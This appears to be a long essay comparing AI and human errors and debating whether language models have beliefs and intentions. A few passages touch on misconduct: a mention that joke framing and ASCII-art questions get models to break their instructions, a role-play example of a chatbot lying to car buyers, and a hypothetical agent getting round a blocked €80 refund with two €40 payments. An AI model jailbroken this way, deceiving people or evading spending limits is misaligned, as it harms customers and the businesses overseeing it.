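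Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If the person errs on 10 of 100 items and the model on 30, kappa cannot exceed about 0.41, even if the model's errors include all of the person's. If one of them makes no errors while the other makes some, kappa is zero. A low kappa may therefore mean only that one is more accurate than the other. Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for a single comparison can be 0.2 wide.

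Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was .331 between pairs of people, but only .068, little better than chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later experiments of this type with confidence intervals. The gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not.

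Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the classifiers very likely use different strategies. They regard shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different methods. However, shared errors are not always necessary. Two copies of the adding model that gets one digit in a hundred wrong at random would use exactly the same method, but they would share errors on thirty-digit sums only by chance, so their kappa would be close to zero. Low consistency is evidence against a shared strategy only when the strategy itself produces the errors.

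### Whether models err where people do

The newer results depend on the material. For pictures, *LAION-C* (2025) finds that the gap between vision models and people is still large, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. On six chart-reading tests, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reports that every model's error patterns matched people's much less closely than people's matched one another's.

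Exam questions give a similar result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, took questions whose difficulty for students was known from field tests, including questions from American medical licensing exams. They treated more than 20 language models as a class of examinees and estimated each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly. These estimates were only weakly related to difficulty for students, and questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models. The meta-analysis *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds that short-answer items on which human markers disagree are not necessarily hard for language models to mark. But markers often disagree because the marking scheme is vague, so this is weaker evidence about where people go wrong.

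AI and human errors match most closely in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models had trouble with the same types of scenario. For example, both did worse when someone was north of a painting than when they were north of a city, although turning around changes neither relation. For Gemma-4-12b, the model that best fitted the human answers, the correlation across question types was 0.89. The match was weaker for single questions, with a correlation of 0.40 in the follow-up set, where scenarios differed only in an irrelevant object. Still, some of the shared errors are oddly specific. People were twice as likely to say that the table got wet when an empty teapot was knocked over as when an empty jar was, and the models showed the same tendency.

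The most accurate models resembled people least, largely because they avoided errors people often made. Gemma-4-12b was right only 61% of the time. So the claim that models err where people do fits some models on some everyday questions, but it fits poorly for strong models on exams.

All of these comparisons require giving people and the model the same items and counting the errors of each against an answer key. Researchers can do this without assuming that the model has beliefs or intentions.

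### Kind, cause and blame

In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove that route in a single-decker. Reason classes this as a *strong habit intrusion*, a slip in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended action. He estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are of this sort. More generally, he thinks that when people lack something they need to perform correctly, such as attention or knowledge, they default to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context.

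Similarly, a language model might give the usual answer to a well-known riddle even when one crucial word has been changed. It is reasonable to compare this behaviour with the bus driver's error, since in both cases a frequent response replaces the right one after a small change. Calling it a slip also assumes that the model intended to answer the altered riddle. The output does not show that, because a model that never registered the change would give the same answer, and its error would be closer to a failure of recognition.

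Claims about what causes a model's answers need evidence beyond the answers themselves, and researchers can get it by examining the model's internal activity. Studdiford and Lupyan studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on a slightly different prompt and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads mattered more when "painting" became "mountain", which should not affect the answer, and others when "north" became "south", which should. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content sharply reduced the model's resemblance to people, while switching off those most sensitive to the abstract relation reduced it less than switching off heads at random. They conclude that the resemblance comes from matching patterns in the content.

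This is a claim about a mechanism, and someone can accept it while denying that the model believes anything. Extending it to people is harder, because nobody disabled any part of the participants' brains. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to infer a shared mechanism from matching responses. Studdiford and Lupyan do have some evidence about people. When they repeated questions to a second group of 70 people, an initial wrong answer raised the likelihood of another by a factor of 3.84, and some participants defended their wrong answers. These results rule out guessing as the whole explanation, but they don't show whether anything in a human brain resembles the heads in the model.

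Comparing AI errors with human errors assumes the most when it assigns blame. James Reason warns against treating errors as a moral issue, and he thinks managers, journalists and lawyers too readily suppose that a terrible outcome must have had an equally terrible cause. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but a similar slip by an operator contributed to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. To blame a person for an error, one has to ask what they knew, what they could control and what care they owed to others.

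Suppose an AI agent refunds €80, which is over a shop's limit, and the manager says that a clerk would have been reprimanded for this, so the agent should be too. She assumes that the agent knew the limit and could have kept to it. But she might instead mean that a shop would never let a new clerk pay out money unchecked, and that whoever set up the agent should have been as careful. This comparison with human error is also about blame, but it attributes knowledge and control only to people.

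### Clustering and confidence

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human errors in their weirdness rather than their number. (They use "mistake" for any error.) People tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who makes one error in calculus will usually make others, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about the subject. Language models' errors, they say, occur at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

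They also describe ways in which AI errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to opinion polls. Models seem to favour words that were common in their training data, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Tricks that work on people, such as passing off a request as a joke, can also get models to break their instructions. Other tricks work on models but wouldn't fool a person. For example, some researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by writing the questions as pictures made of typed symbols.

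The claim about clustering does not hold up well. Claude Opus 4.6's illegal chess moves were heavily concentrated in unfamiliar positions, and the errors Studdiford and Lupyan recorded occurred in the same types of scenario across many models. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes a line of research, called slice discovery, that looks for the types of data on which a model is prone to err, which would be pointless if errors were spread evenly.

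Errors also persist when someone asks again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), which concerns models that report what is in an image, finds that when a model's first answer is wrong, asking the same model again seldom produces a different one. In one comparison with GPT-6.1 on 260 items, checking against a second answer from the same model caught 6 of 23 errors, and checking against a different model caught 9. These counts are small, but they suggest that the errors don't come and go at random. They also suggest a limit to one of the remedies that Schneier and Sanders propose, which is asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. Repetition can expose a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man, but it does much less to expose an error that the model makes every time.

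Li and colleagues' results show that a teacher who knows which questions students find hard cannot use that knowledge to predict which ones a model will miss. Errors that cluster where people do not expect them will look random. James Reason counts the belief that human errors come "out of the blue" as a myth, and both human and AI errors may seem random because people do not know where to expect them.

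Schneier and Sanders have more support for their claim about confidence, though the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's difficulty ratings could identify the questions it would itself get wrong. Their score is the chance that a question the model missed had a higher rating than one it got right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the models scored close to that. However, the models were rating difficulty for students, with the correct answer in front of them, rather than stating how sure they were of their own answers. The participants who defended their wrong answers also show that people do not always admit ignorance when they make errors.

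"Confident" can describe an answer worded without hedges such as "perhaps", a high probability that the model assigns to its tokens, or a feeling of certainty. Researchers can check the first two without deciding whether a model feels anything, and a complaint about misleading answers can be based on the wording alone.

### Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit

The usual labels for a chatbot's false statements come from human psychology, and each implies a different explanation of the error. A person who *hallucinates* seems to perceive something that is not there. Applied literally to a chatbot, the word would imply a perceptual experience, but researchers seldom mean that. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible false statements. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) uses it for one type of error in descriptions of pictures,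 alongside errors of detection and recognition. A reader can look for such errors by comparing the description with the picture. Used this way, the label describes the output without implying any experience.

A language model produces its true and false statements by the same process, so calling the false ones "hallucinations" can mislead. The word suggests a system that normally perceives the world correctly and occasionally perceives things that aren't there.

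*Confabulation* is what some patients with damaged memories do when they fill a gap with an invented story that they sincerely believe. The literal sense therefore implies a memory, a belief and no wish to deceive. Schneier and Sanders use "confabulate" for models that invent plausible but ridiculous explanations of their own errors. A writer can also use the word without implying belief, to mean that the system lacked the information and produced a plausible substitute. But that is a claim about the cause of the error, so it needs evidence that the information was missing. If a model gives a false date in reply to one wording of a question and the right date in reply to another, it had the information in some form, and "confabulation" would be the wrong word.

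Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both labels. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of *bullshit*, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish *hard* bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from *soft* bullshit, which doesn't require that intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text rather than to represent the world.

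Hard bullshit requires an intention. Soft bullshit is meant not to, but "without concern for the truth" can be read in two ways. If it means an attitude of not caring, it still requires something that could have cared. If it means only that truth plays no part in producing the output, a coin flipped to choose between "yes" and "no" qualifies, and the label no longer implies a mind. Applying the label is then a factual claim about how an answer was produced, which can be true of some answers and false of others. For example, where developers have rewarded a model for mathematical answers that pass an automated check, correctness has helped shape what it writes.

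"Soft bullshit" describes how an answer was produced, whether or not the answer is true. If DeepSeek-V3 had given Kalai's real birthday by luck, its answer would have been correct but produced in the same way as "03-07". Someone who wants to say that an answer is false should call it an error instead.

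## Arguments for and against attributing beliefs and intentions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a language model that finished its training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked who the world champions are, the model answers "France", the winners in 2018. "It believed that France were the champions" is a good explanation of the error because we can use it to predict the model's other answers. The model should answer "France" again if the user rephrases the question, name France's captain as the last man to lift the trophy, and change both answers if it reads a report of the 2022 final.

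Attributing a belief to DeepSeek-V3 works badly as an explanation of its answers about Adam Kalai's birthday. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, so anyone who explained the first by saying "it believed that he was born on 3 July" would have wrongly expected the same date on the second attempt.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system literally has beliefs when attributing beliefs to it explains its behavior well. Some arguments are based on what the system does, and others on what researchers find inside it.

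### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the strategy of treating something as a rational agent the *intentional stance*. Someone taking this stance works out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly. The *physical stance* means predicting behaviour from the laws of physics, and the *design stance* means predicting it from what something is meant to do. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) gives the examples of a piece of wood, whose behaviour can be predicted from its size and weight, and a chainsaw, where it helps to know that pulling the cord starts the chain. People say that a chainsaw "doesn't want to start" only because they have no simpler explanation to hand.

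The intentional stance assumes rationality, so it works poorly for errors that no sensible combination of beliefs and aims would produce. Dennett advises explaining these by the system's design or physics instead. If a chess program gives away its queen, an opponent may first look for a trap. If there is none, a programmer can look for a bug, and if the code is sound, an engineer can test the hardware. ChatGPT's queen jump also needs this kind of explanation, because no sensible set of beliefs about chess would lead to it. Beliefs can still explain the answer "France", since a sensible agent with old information would give it.

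The intentional stance is justified by its success in predicting behaviour, and every output that has to be explained some other way is one it failed to predict. If half of a system's answers needed another explanation, there would be little reason left to speak of its beliefs. The theory is therefore open to counterevidence, though it can look protected when good outputs count as evidence of belief and bad ones are attributed to engineering.

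Dennett's view is a form of *interpretationism*, which holds that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this theory to language models. On the library view, a model's words have meaning only because human authors meant something by them. That view is harder to maintain when a model produces a name that refers to something no author had named. The paper argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain the new name more easily than details of the model's implementation do. It concludes only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have such states.

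Intentions need more stability than beliefs, because an agent must keep an intention until it acts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. It finds that their behaviour in games suggests rich plans, but calls the data "not decisive". The discount codes in Claude's shop count against attributing intentions. Claude announced that it would stop the discounts, but anyone who relied on this to conclude that it intended to stop them would have been misled.

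### Davidson on belief and error

Donald Davidson argued in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk" that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, which requires a grasp of the difference between true and false belief. He thought that only creatures that interpret one another's speech have this grasp. These claims imply that dogs have no beliefs, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject his condition for belief.

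A chatbot can define "mistaken" and apologise for an error, but a model that apologises whenever a user complains would also do so when the user is wrong. Withdrawing an answer when an objection is sound and keeping it when the objection is baseless would be better evidence that the model understands it might be wrong. A coding agent passes a simple version of this test when it runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the faulty line. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on how much Davidson's condition demands, and a critic who requires a concept of belief will not accept the correction as sufficient.

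Davidson's second claim is that a false belief needs a background of true ones. We say that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. But if they had hardly any true beliefs about the earth, it would be unclear whether their false belief was about the earth.

One argument against attributing beliefs to AI systems starts from the premise that being wrong about a subject requires a background of true beliefs. A person who makes an error usually still has that background, but an AI system's errors can be so odd that it seems to lack it. If the system lacks the true beliefs that would make its error an error about chess, it has no beliefs about chess, not even false ones.

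Schneier and Sanders's example of a model that generates the claim that cabbages eat goats shows how much Davidson's claim rules out. If the model's other outputs state that cabbages are vegetables, that they have no mouths and that goats like leaves, they supply the background, and "cabbages eat goats" looks like a stray output that conflicts with the rest. If its other answers about cabbages are equally wild, nothing makes cabbages their topic. Davidson's claim rules out attributing the belief that cabbages eat goats in both cases, but it rules out attributing any beliefs about cabbages only in the second. We can't tell from one odd sentence which case we are in.

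People are also inconsistent. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and nobody concludes from it that these people have no beliefs about Noah. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, points out that we generally tolerate such failures more in people than in language models.

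The argument also treats belief as all or nothing, though it can come in degrees in two ways. First, a system can be more or less confident. A model might give "France" a probability of 60% and "Argentina" 40%, and sampling would then produce both answers from a single, unchanging state of uncertainty. (The comparison with people is imperfect, since a person who was 60% sure would not usually alternate between the two.) Second, a system can show more or less of the behaviour that goes with a belief. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, favours attributing belief-like states to language models in this limited and graded way. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom proposed illegal chess moves in familiar openings but usually did in scattered positions, so it would show much of the behaviour that goes with believing a piece can't make a given move in the openings, and little of it in the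 scattered positions. Odd errors therefore count against beliefs about the topics and settings in which they are common, but are much weaker evidence that a system has no beliefs at all.

### Shanahan's case against literal belief

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has a different objection, which would apply even to a chatbot that never made an odd error. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives an example in which Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple program built on a language model. Both correctly answer "Burundi". Bob wants to inform Alice, and if she doubts him he can look at a map or ask somebody. The model inside BOT works out which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is,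 just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about twinkling. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, but an encyclopaedia also contains knowledge and has no beliefs.

He also says that something counts as a belief about the world we share only if its holder can revise its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world, which BOT can't do.

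Van Dijk answers the first part by arguing that learning to predict words leads a model to represent grammatical structure and relations of meaning, such as the one between Amsterdam and the Netherlands, and that these representations can't be reduced to the training text or the training objective. That is a fair reply to "all it does is predict", but it doesn't show that a model meets the condition about evidence, since an encyclopaedia with excellent cross-references still couldn't find out that one of its entries was wrong.

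In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) argues that whether the word "belief" is apt depends on what the whole system can do. He explains that he never meant to say that systems based on large language models cannot have beliefs. The word is least apt for a bare model that computes probabilities, a little more apt for a chatbot, more apt again for systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code, and most apt for robots. He thinks the word is most natural when someone asks whether a pot is full and someone else goes over and looks.

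By this standard, part of the case from 2022 depended on what the systems of that time could do. The shop's agent can't look into a pot, but it can open the payment records. If it writes that a customer paid €80, then finds that she paid €60 and corrects itself, it has learned something and changed what it does. Shanahan's criterion then supports speaking of its beliefs about payments with fewer reservations. The criterion doesn't support this for a chatbot that answers from its weights and cannot check anything.

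### Role play

Shanahan and his co-authors also suggested keeping the everyday words without taking them literally, by describing a chatbot as *role-playing* a character. On this view, the model that answers "France" is playing a helpful, well-informed person in 2018 and doesn't itself believe the answer.

One argument against attributing beliefs and intentions to a chatbot uses the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that writes no hidden notes never picks one and only makes each answer consistent with the previous ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. "It was thinking of a teapot" would therefore be a false explanation of its earlier answers, even if it sounded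 natural during the game.

The role-play view distinguishes three ways a chatbot can produce a falsehood, and Shanahan and colleagues propose behavioural tests for them. If the chatbot is making things up, repeated sampling will produce answers with very different meanings, as with Kalai's birthday. If it is playing an honest character and has wrong information in its weights, the answers will hardly vary. If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also hardly vary, but they should change with the listener. In their example, a chatbot is selling an overpriced car to two buyers, one who knows its mileage but not its age and one who knows its age but not its mileage. A dishonest seller has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the deception.

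Someone who attributed beliefs and intentions to the model would use these tests. "It plays someone who believes that France are the champions" and "it believes that France are the champions" lead to different expectations only when the role changes. An actor who plays Napoleon still knows what year it is, and will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot has nothing comparable underneath and is role play "all the way down". Shevlin objects that comparisons with role play usually presuppose an agent who is playing the role. If there is no such agent, the comparison is much less informative.

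Shanahan and colleagues were also writing about base models, which have had only pretraining, and they say it is unclear how far their view holds after further training. Developers now train chatbots extensively to behave as one particular assistant. If that assistant's answers about football stayed the same through every change of tone and task, there would be less difference between playing a role that has beliefs about football and having those beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues also stress that an agent can do harm even if it is only playing a role. For example, an agent playing a careless clerk could still lose a shop €80.

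### A modest case for attribution

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) respond to people who reject every attribution of mental states to language models. They identify two common strategies for rejecting these attributions. The first is to point to models' failures on slightly altered tasks. Whether this succeeds depends on whether something other than a missing capacity could explain the failures. The second is to argue from how a model is trained or how it works inside that a system that predicts tokens or multiplies matrices does not need beliefs, or could not have them.

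To show that beliefs are unnecessary, the second strategy needs an explanation that competes with the belief explanation and is better than it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that its explanation meets either condition. A woman reaches for a glass because certain nerve cells fired and also because she wants water, and most people accept both explanations. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication excludes belief in a machine has to explain why the firing of nerve cells doesn't exclude it in the woman. The explanation "it predicted the next token" is simpler than the belief explanation, but it fits the answer "France" no better than it would have fitted "Argentina" or "Brazil", and it gives no indication of what the model will answer next.

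Anyone who argues that a model *could not* have beliefs has to name something that beliefs require and models lack, such as a body or a history of conversation with other speakers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that cognitive science has not settled what mental states require, and that it is hard to prove that a model lacks a given inner state, such as a representation of what its reader has in mind.

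They accept that one argument of this type has force. Training text is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains why a model writes such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. They therefore urge caution about attributing consciousness and other mental states with demanding requirements, but allow attributing states with weaker ones. Their main example of the latter uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, in which believing something means having an internal state that represents it and has the usual causes and effects of a belief. Even if this account of human belief is incomplete, they argue, it describes a minimal but genuine kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief", that a language model might have.

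Grzankowski and colleagues call this position *modest inflationism*. Its weakest support is that ordinary people readily attribute minds to chatbots. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. If this readiness were good evidence, it would support the claim that chatbots are conscious, which is the claim Grzankowski and colleagues are most cautious about. They can answer that such evidence can be defeated, and that the point about training text defeats it for consciousness. But then the case for attributing beliefs depends on whether models have states that meet Fodor's conditions, which popular opinion can't establish.

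In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers avoids the dispute over the word "belief" by defining a new term. A system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define his term. A model that is inconsistent on some topics lacks quasi-beliefs about those topics, but he thinks current models are consistent enough on others to have many.

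Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this definition postpones the question. It does, but often that is harmless. A manager who wants to know why an AI agent refunded €80 learns a lot from hearing that it quasi-believed the limit was €100. The delay is more of a problem if she wants to know whether the agent violated a rule, because a violation requires knowledge and intention, and the definition doesn't settle whether quasi-knowledge and quasi-intention are enough.

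In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical argument that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's answer "France" is not strictly false, because it has no literal meaning. But a misprinted timetable has no intentions either, and passengers who rely on it still miss their trains. Those who accept the argument can still count a model's errors by what a competent reader would take the words to mean, but they can't claim that the model *asserted* something false.

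### When an internal state counts as a belief

Two models could give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers look for beliefs in a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

Evidence that a model represents something does not establish that the model believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even creatures with beliefs have many representations that are not beliefs, and that beliefs differ from the rest in their standard of correctness. For example, a model that continues Tolkien's story has to keep track of Frodo's return to the Shire. The representation serves that purpose even though Frodo never existed, whereas a belief that he returned would be false.

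Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a model's internal state as a belief. *Accuracy* requires the state to generally match the facts on subjects the model should be well informed about. *Coherence* requires the values it gives to related claims to be consistent, so that a high value for "France won in 2018" goes with a low value for "France did not win in 2018". *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works for football. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. The conditions come in degrees, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent by the measures that current probes use, most of them unrelated to belief.

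The most important criterion for distinguishing a belief from information that is merely present is whether the network uses it. A probe might detect a pattern that correlates with true statements but has no effect on the rest of the network. To rule this out, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the network's answers change accordingly.

An interpretationist will say that a system that behaves as if it had a belief has one, whatever its internal workings. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations. But examining a system's internals cannot replace studying its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* counts a representation's connection to action among the features that would make it a belief, and checking that connection requires observing what the system does.

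### Right answers inside, wrong answers outside

In 2024, several results suggested that models sometimes have the right answer but give a wrong one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely and trained probes on the activations at the exact words that contained the answer. Using those words made the probes much better at detecting errors. The probes could also distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and the researchers concluded that a model may encode the correct answer yet frequently generate an incorrect one. The models they studied are now several generations old.

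*Inside-Out* (2025) made the claim more precise. Its authors compared ways of ranking possible answers to a question. *External* methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while *internal* methods can use its activations as well. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal method ranks the answers more accurately than any external one. In all three models they tested, the internal method did better, by 40% on average in relative terms. (If the best external method scored 0.50, for instance, a gap of that size would put the internal one at 0.70.)

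*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It separates false answers that come from a strong but misleading association with the subject of the question from those that have no strong association behind them. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would probably be an example of the first kind, and naming an arbitrary town as the birthplace of someone obscure is an example of the second. The researchers tested how well methods based on a model's internal states could tell false answers from true ones, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the LLaMA model, the scores were about 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only about 0.48 to 0.69 on errors with one. The researchers concluded that the internal signals mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether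 what it recalls is true.

The probes have trouble detecting the first group of errors, which weakens the idea that a model has an inner register of truth that its output sometimes ignores. This finding fits well with attributing ordinary false beliefs. A person who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia recalls it just as he recalls that Paris is the capital of France, and nothing inside him marks the error as false. Inventing a birthplace, though, is probably easy to distinguish from remembering one. On this reading, "it believed that p" describes the first group of errors well and the second poorly.

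In the remaining cases, a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. The output is still an error by the norm of truth, but calling it a slip in Norman's sense would also require that the model intended to give the right answer. Suppose a kitchen scale's sensor registers 500 grams and its display shows 510. The correct value is inside the scale, and engineers would look for a fault between the sensor and the display, but nobody would say that the scale intended to show 500.

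Whether a language model is any different depends mostly on the use condition. If only the researchers' probe can extract the right answer, the model contains information that it doesn't use, so it doesn't hold a belief and its wrong answer isn't a slip. Some of the probe's success may also come from its training on answers that people had already marked as right or wrong. But if the same internal state leads the model to pick the right answer from a list, reject its own wrong answer when it checks its work, and draw correct conclusions in later steps, then that state does much of what a belief does, and the wrong answer looks more like a slip. The ranking results in *Inside-Out* don't show that an internal state does all this, because an internal method can rank answers well by reading information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

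### Whether behaviour can be evidence at all

Because people so easily see minds in machines, someone might adopt the strict rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, identifies this rule in arguments by Marcus and by the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, and argues that it has an absurd consequence.

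Let $H$ be the claim that a system has some ability, such as understanding language. Let $E$ be its success on a test, and $A$ the presence of a feature that some theory says matters, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&1.\quad \Pr(H\mid E)=\Pr(H)\\
&2.\quad \Pr(H\mid E,A)>\Pr(H\mid A)\\
&3.\quad \Pr(H\mid \neg E,\neg A)<\Pr(H\mid \neg A)\\
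&4.\quad \Pr(H\mid E,A)>\Pr(H\mid E)
\end{aligned}$$

By the first condition, success alone tells us nothing about the ability. By the second, success does count in favour of the ability if the feature is present, and by the third, failure counts against it if the feature is absent. The fourth makes success stronger evidence when we also know that the feature is there. Together they imply that

$$\Pr(A\mid \neg E)>\Pr(A\mid E),$$

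so a system that fails the test is *more* likely to have the feature than one that passes.

An example with numbers shows why. Suppose these are the chances that a system has the ability:

| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 80% | 30% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 10% |

Passing goes with a higher chance of the ability in both columns, as conditions 2 and 3 require. Under condition 1, however, passing must make no difference overall. This is possible only if systems that pass have the feature less often than systems that fail, which cancels the advantage of passing. If 20% of the systems that pass have the feature and 60% of those that fail have it, the chance of the ability is 40% in both groups. Rushing remarks that by this reasoning we should think a rubbish bin more likely to have the feature after it fails to answer our questions, and a student less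 likely to have it after she answers them.

The proof depends on condition 1, under which behaviour is no evidence at all. A more careful sceptic could say that behaviour is weak evidence. Rushing argues that this leads either to the same absurdity or to the view that sophisticated behaviour is very common. For fluent text, the second option no longer seems absurd, because chatbots produce so much of it. A sceptic can accept that fluent text is common and ask for behaviour that would be hard to produce without the ability. That request is reasonable, and it makes the choice of test more important than whether behaviour counts in general.

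### What the two sides should expect

As a test case, the table compares three explanations of the answer "France" by what each leads us to expect when the user continues the conversation.

| What the user does next | The model believes it | The model is guessing | The model matches familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | Same answer | Answers vary | Same answer |
| Asks in unfamiliar words | Same answer | Answers vary | Answer often changes |
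| Asks whose captain last lifted the trophy | France's | No steady link with the first answer | Depends on the wording of this question |
| Supplies a report of the 2022 final | Both answers change | Answers may follow the report | Only answers worded like the report change |

The last column depends on a particular hypothesis about how the model works. As Grzankowski and colleagues observe, the claim that a model predicts tokens is compatible with every cell in the table, so anyone who wants to use an experiment to deny the belief needs a more specific hypothesis. The person attributing the belief can also be wrong. If the model accepts the report, says that Argentina are the champions and then names France's captain as the last to lift the trophy, "it believed that France were the champions" fails as an explanation, and calling it a "quasi-belief" doesn't help.

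Some disagreements will remain whichever result in the table occurs. The role-play view and the belief view predict the same answers until someone changes the character the model is playing. An account that requires an internal state also predicts that altering the state will change the answers about the champions and the captain together. Whether the model is conscious makes no difference to any cell in the table.

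Attributing an intention to an agent lets us predict how it will respond to obstacles. Suppose the shop's software blocks the agent's €80 refund. If the agent intended the customer to have €80, we would expect it to look for another way, perhaps by making two payments of €40. If it was only continuing a familiar pattern of complaint and refund, it is more likely to repeat the request or report that the payment failed.

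## When an error shows that a capacity is missing

A system that cannot do something will usually fail when it tries, but a system that can do it may also fail. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely a capable system would be to fail the same test. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have some capacity as to lack it. A model without the capacity has a 95% chance of failing. A model with it has a 40% chance of failing anyway, because the required answer format may trip it up. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the probability that the capacity is missing from 50% to only

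$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.40}\approx 70\%.$$

If the tester corrects the format, so that a capable model has only a 5% chance of failing, the same calculation gives 95%. Asking a hundred more questions in the old format would help much less, because a model that fails one question because of the format will probably fail the others too.

### Making the comparison fair

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced this problem. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that machines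 should be tested in a similar way, and describes three ways to design such tests, mostly with examples from image classifiers.

One way to test whether an error shows a missing capacity is to give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a classifier label it a dog, although people see no difference. Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, and the human eye blurs many others. Researchers therefore put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled the classifiers. The altered cats looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly called them dogs.

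People can also take the test under the machine's limitations. Classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices agreed with the classifiers' more often than chance would predict.

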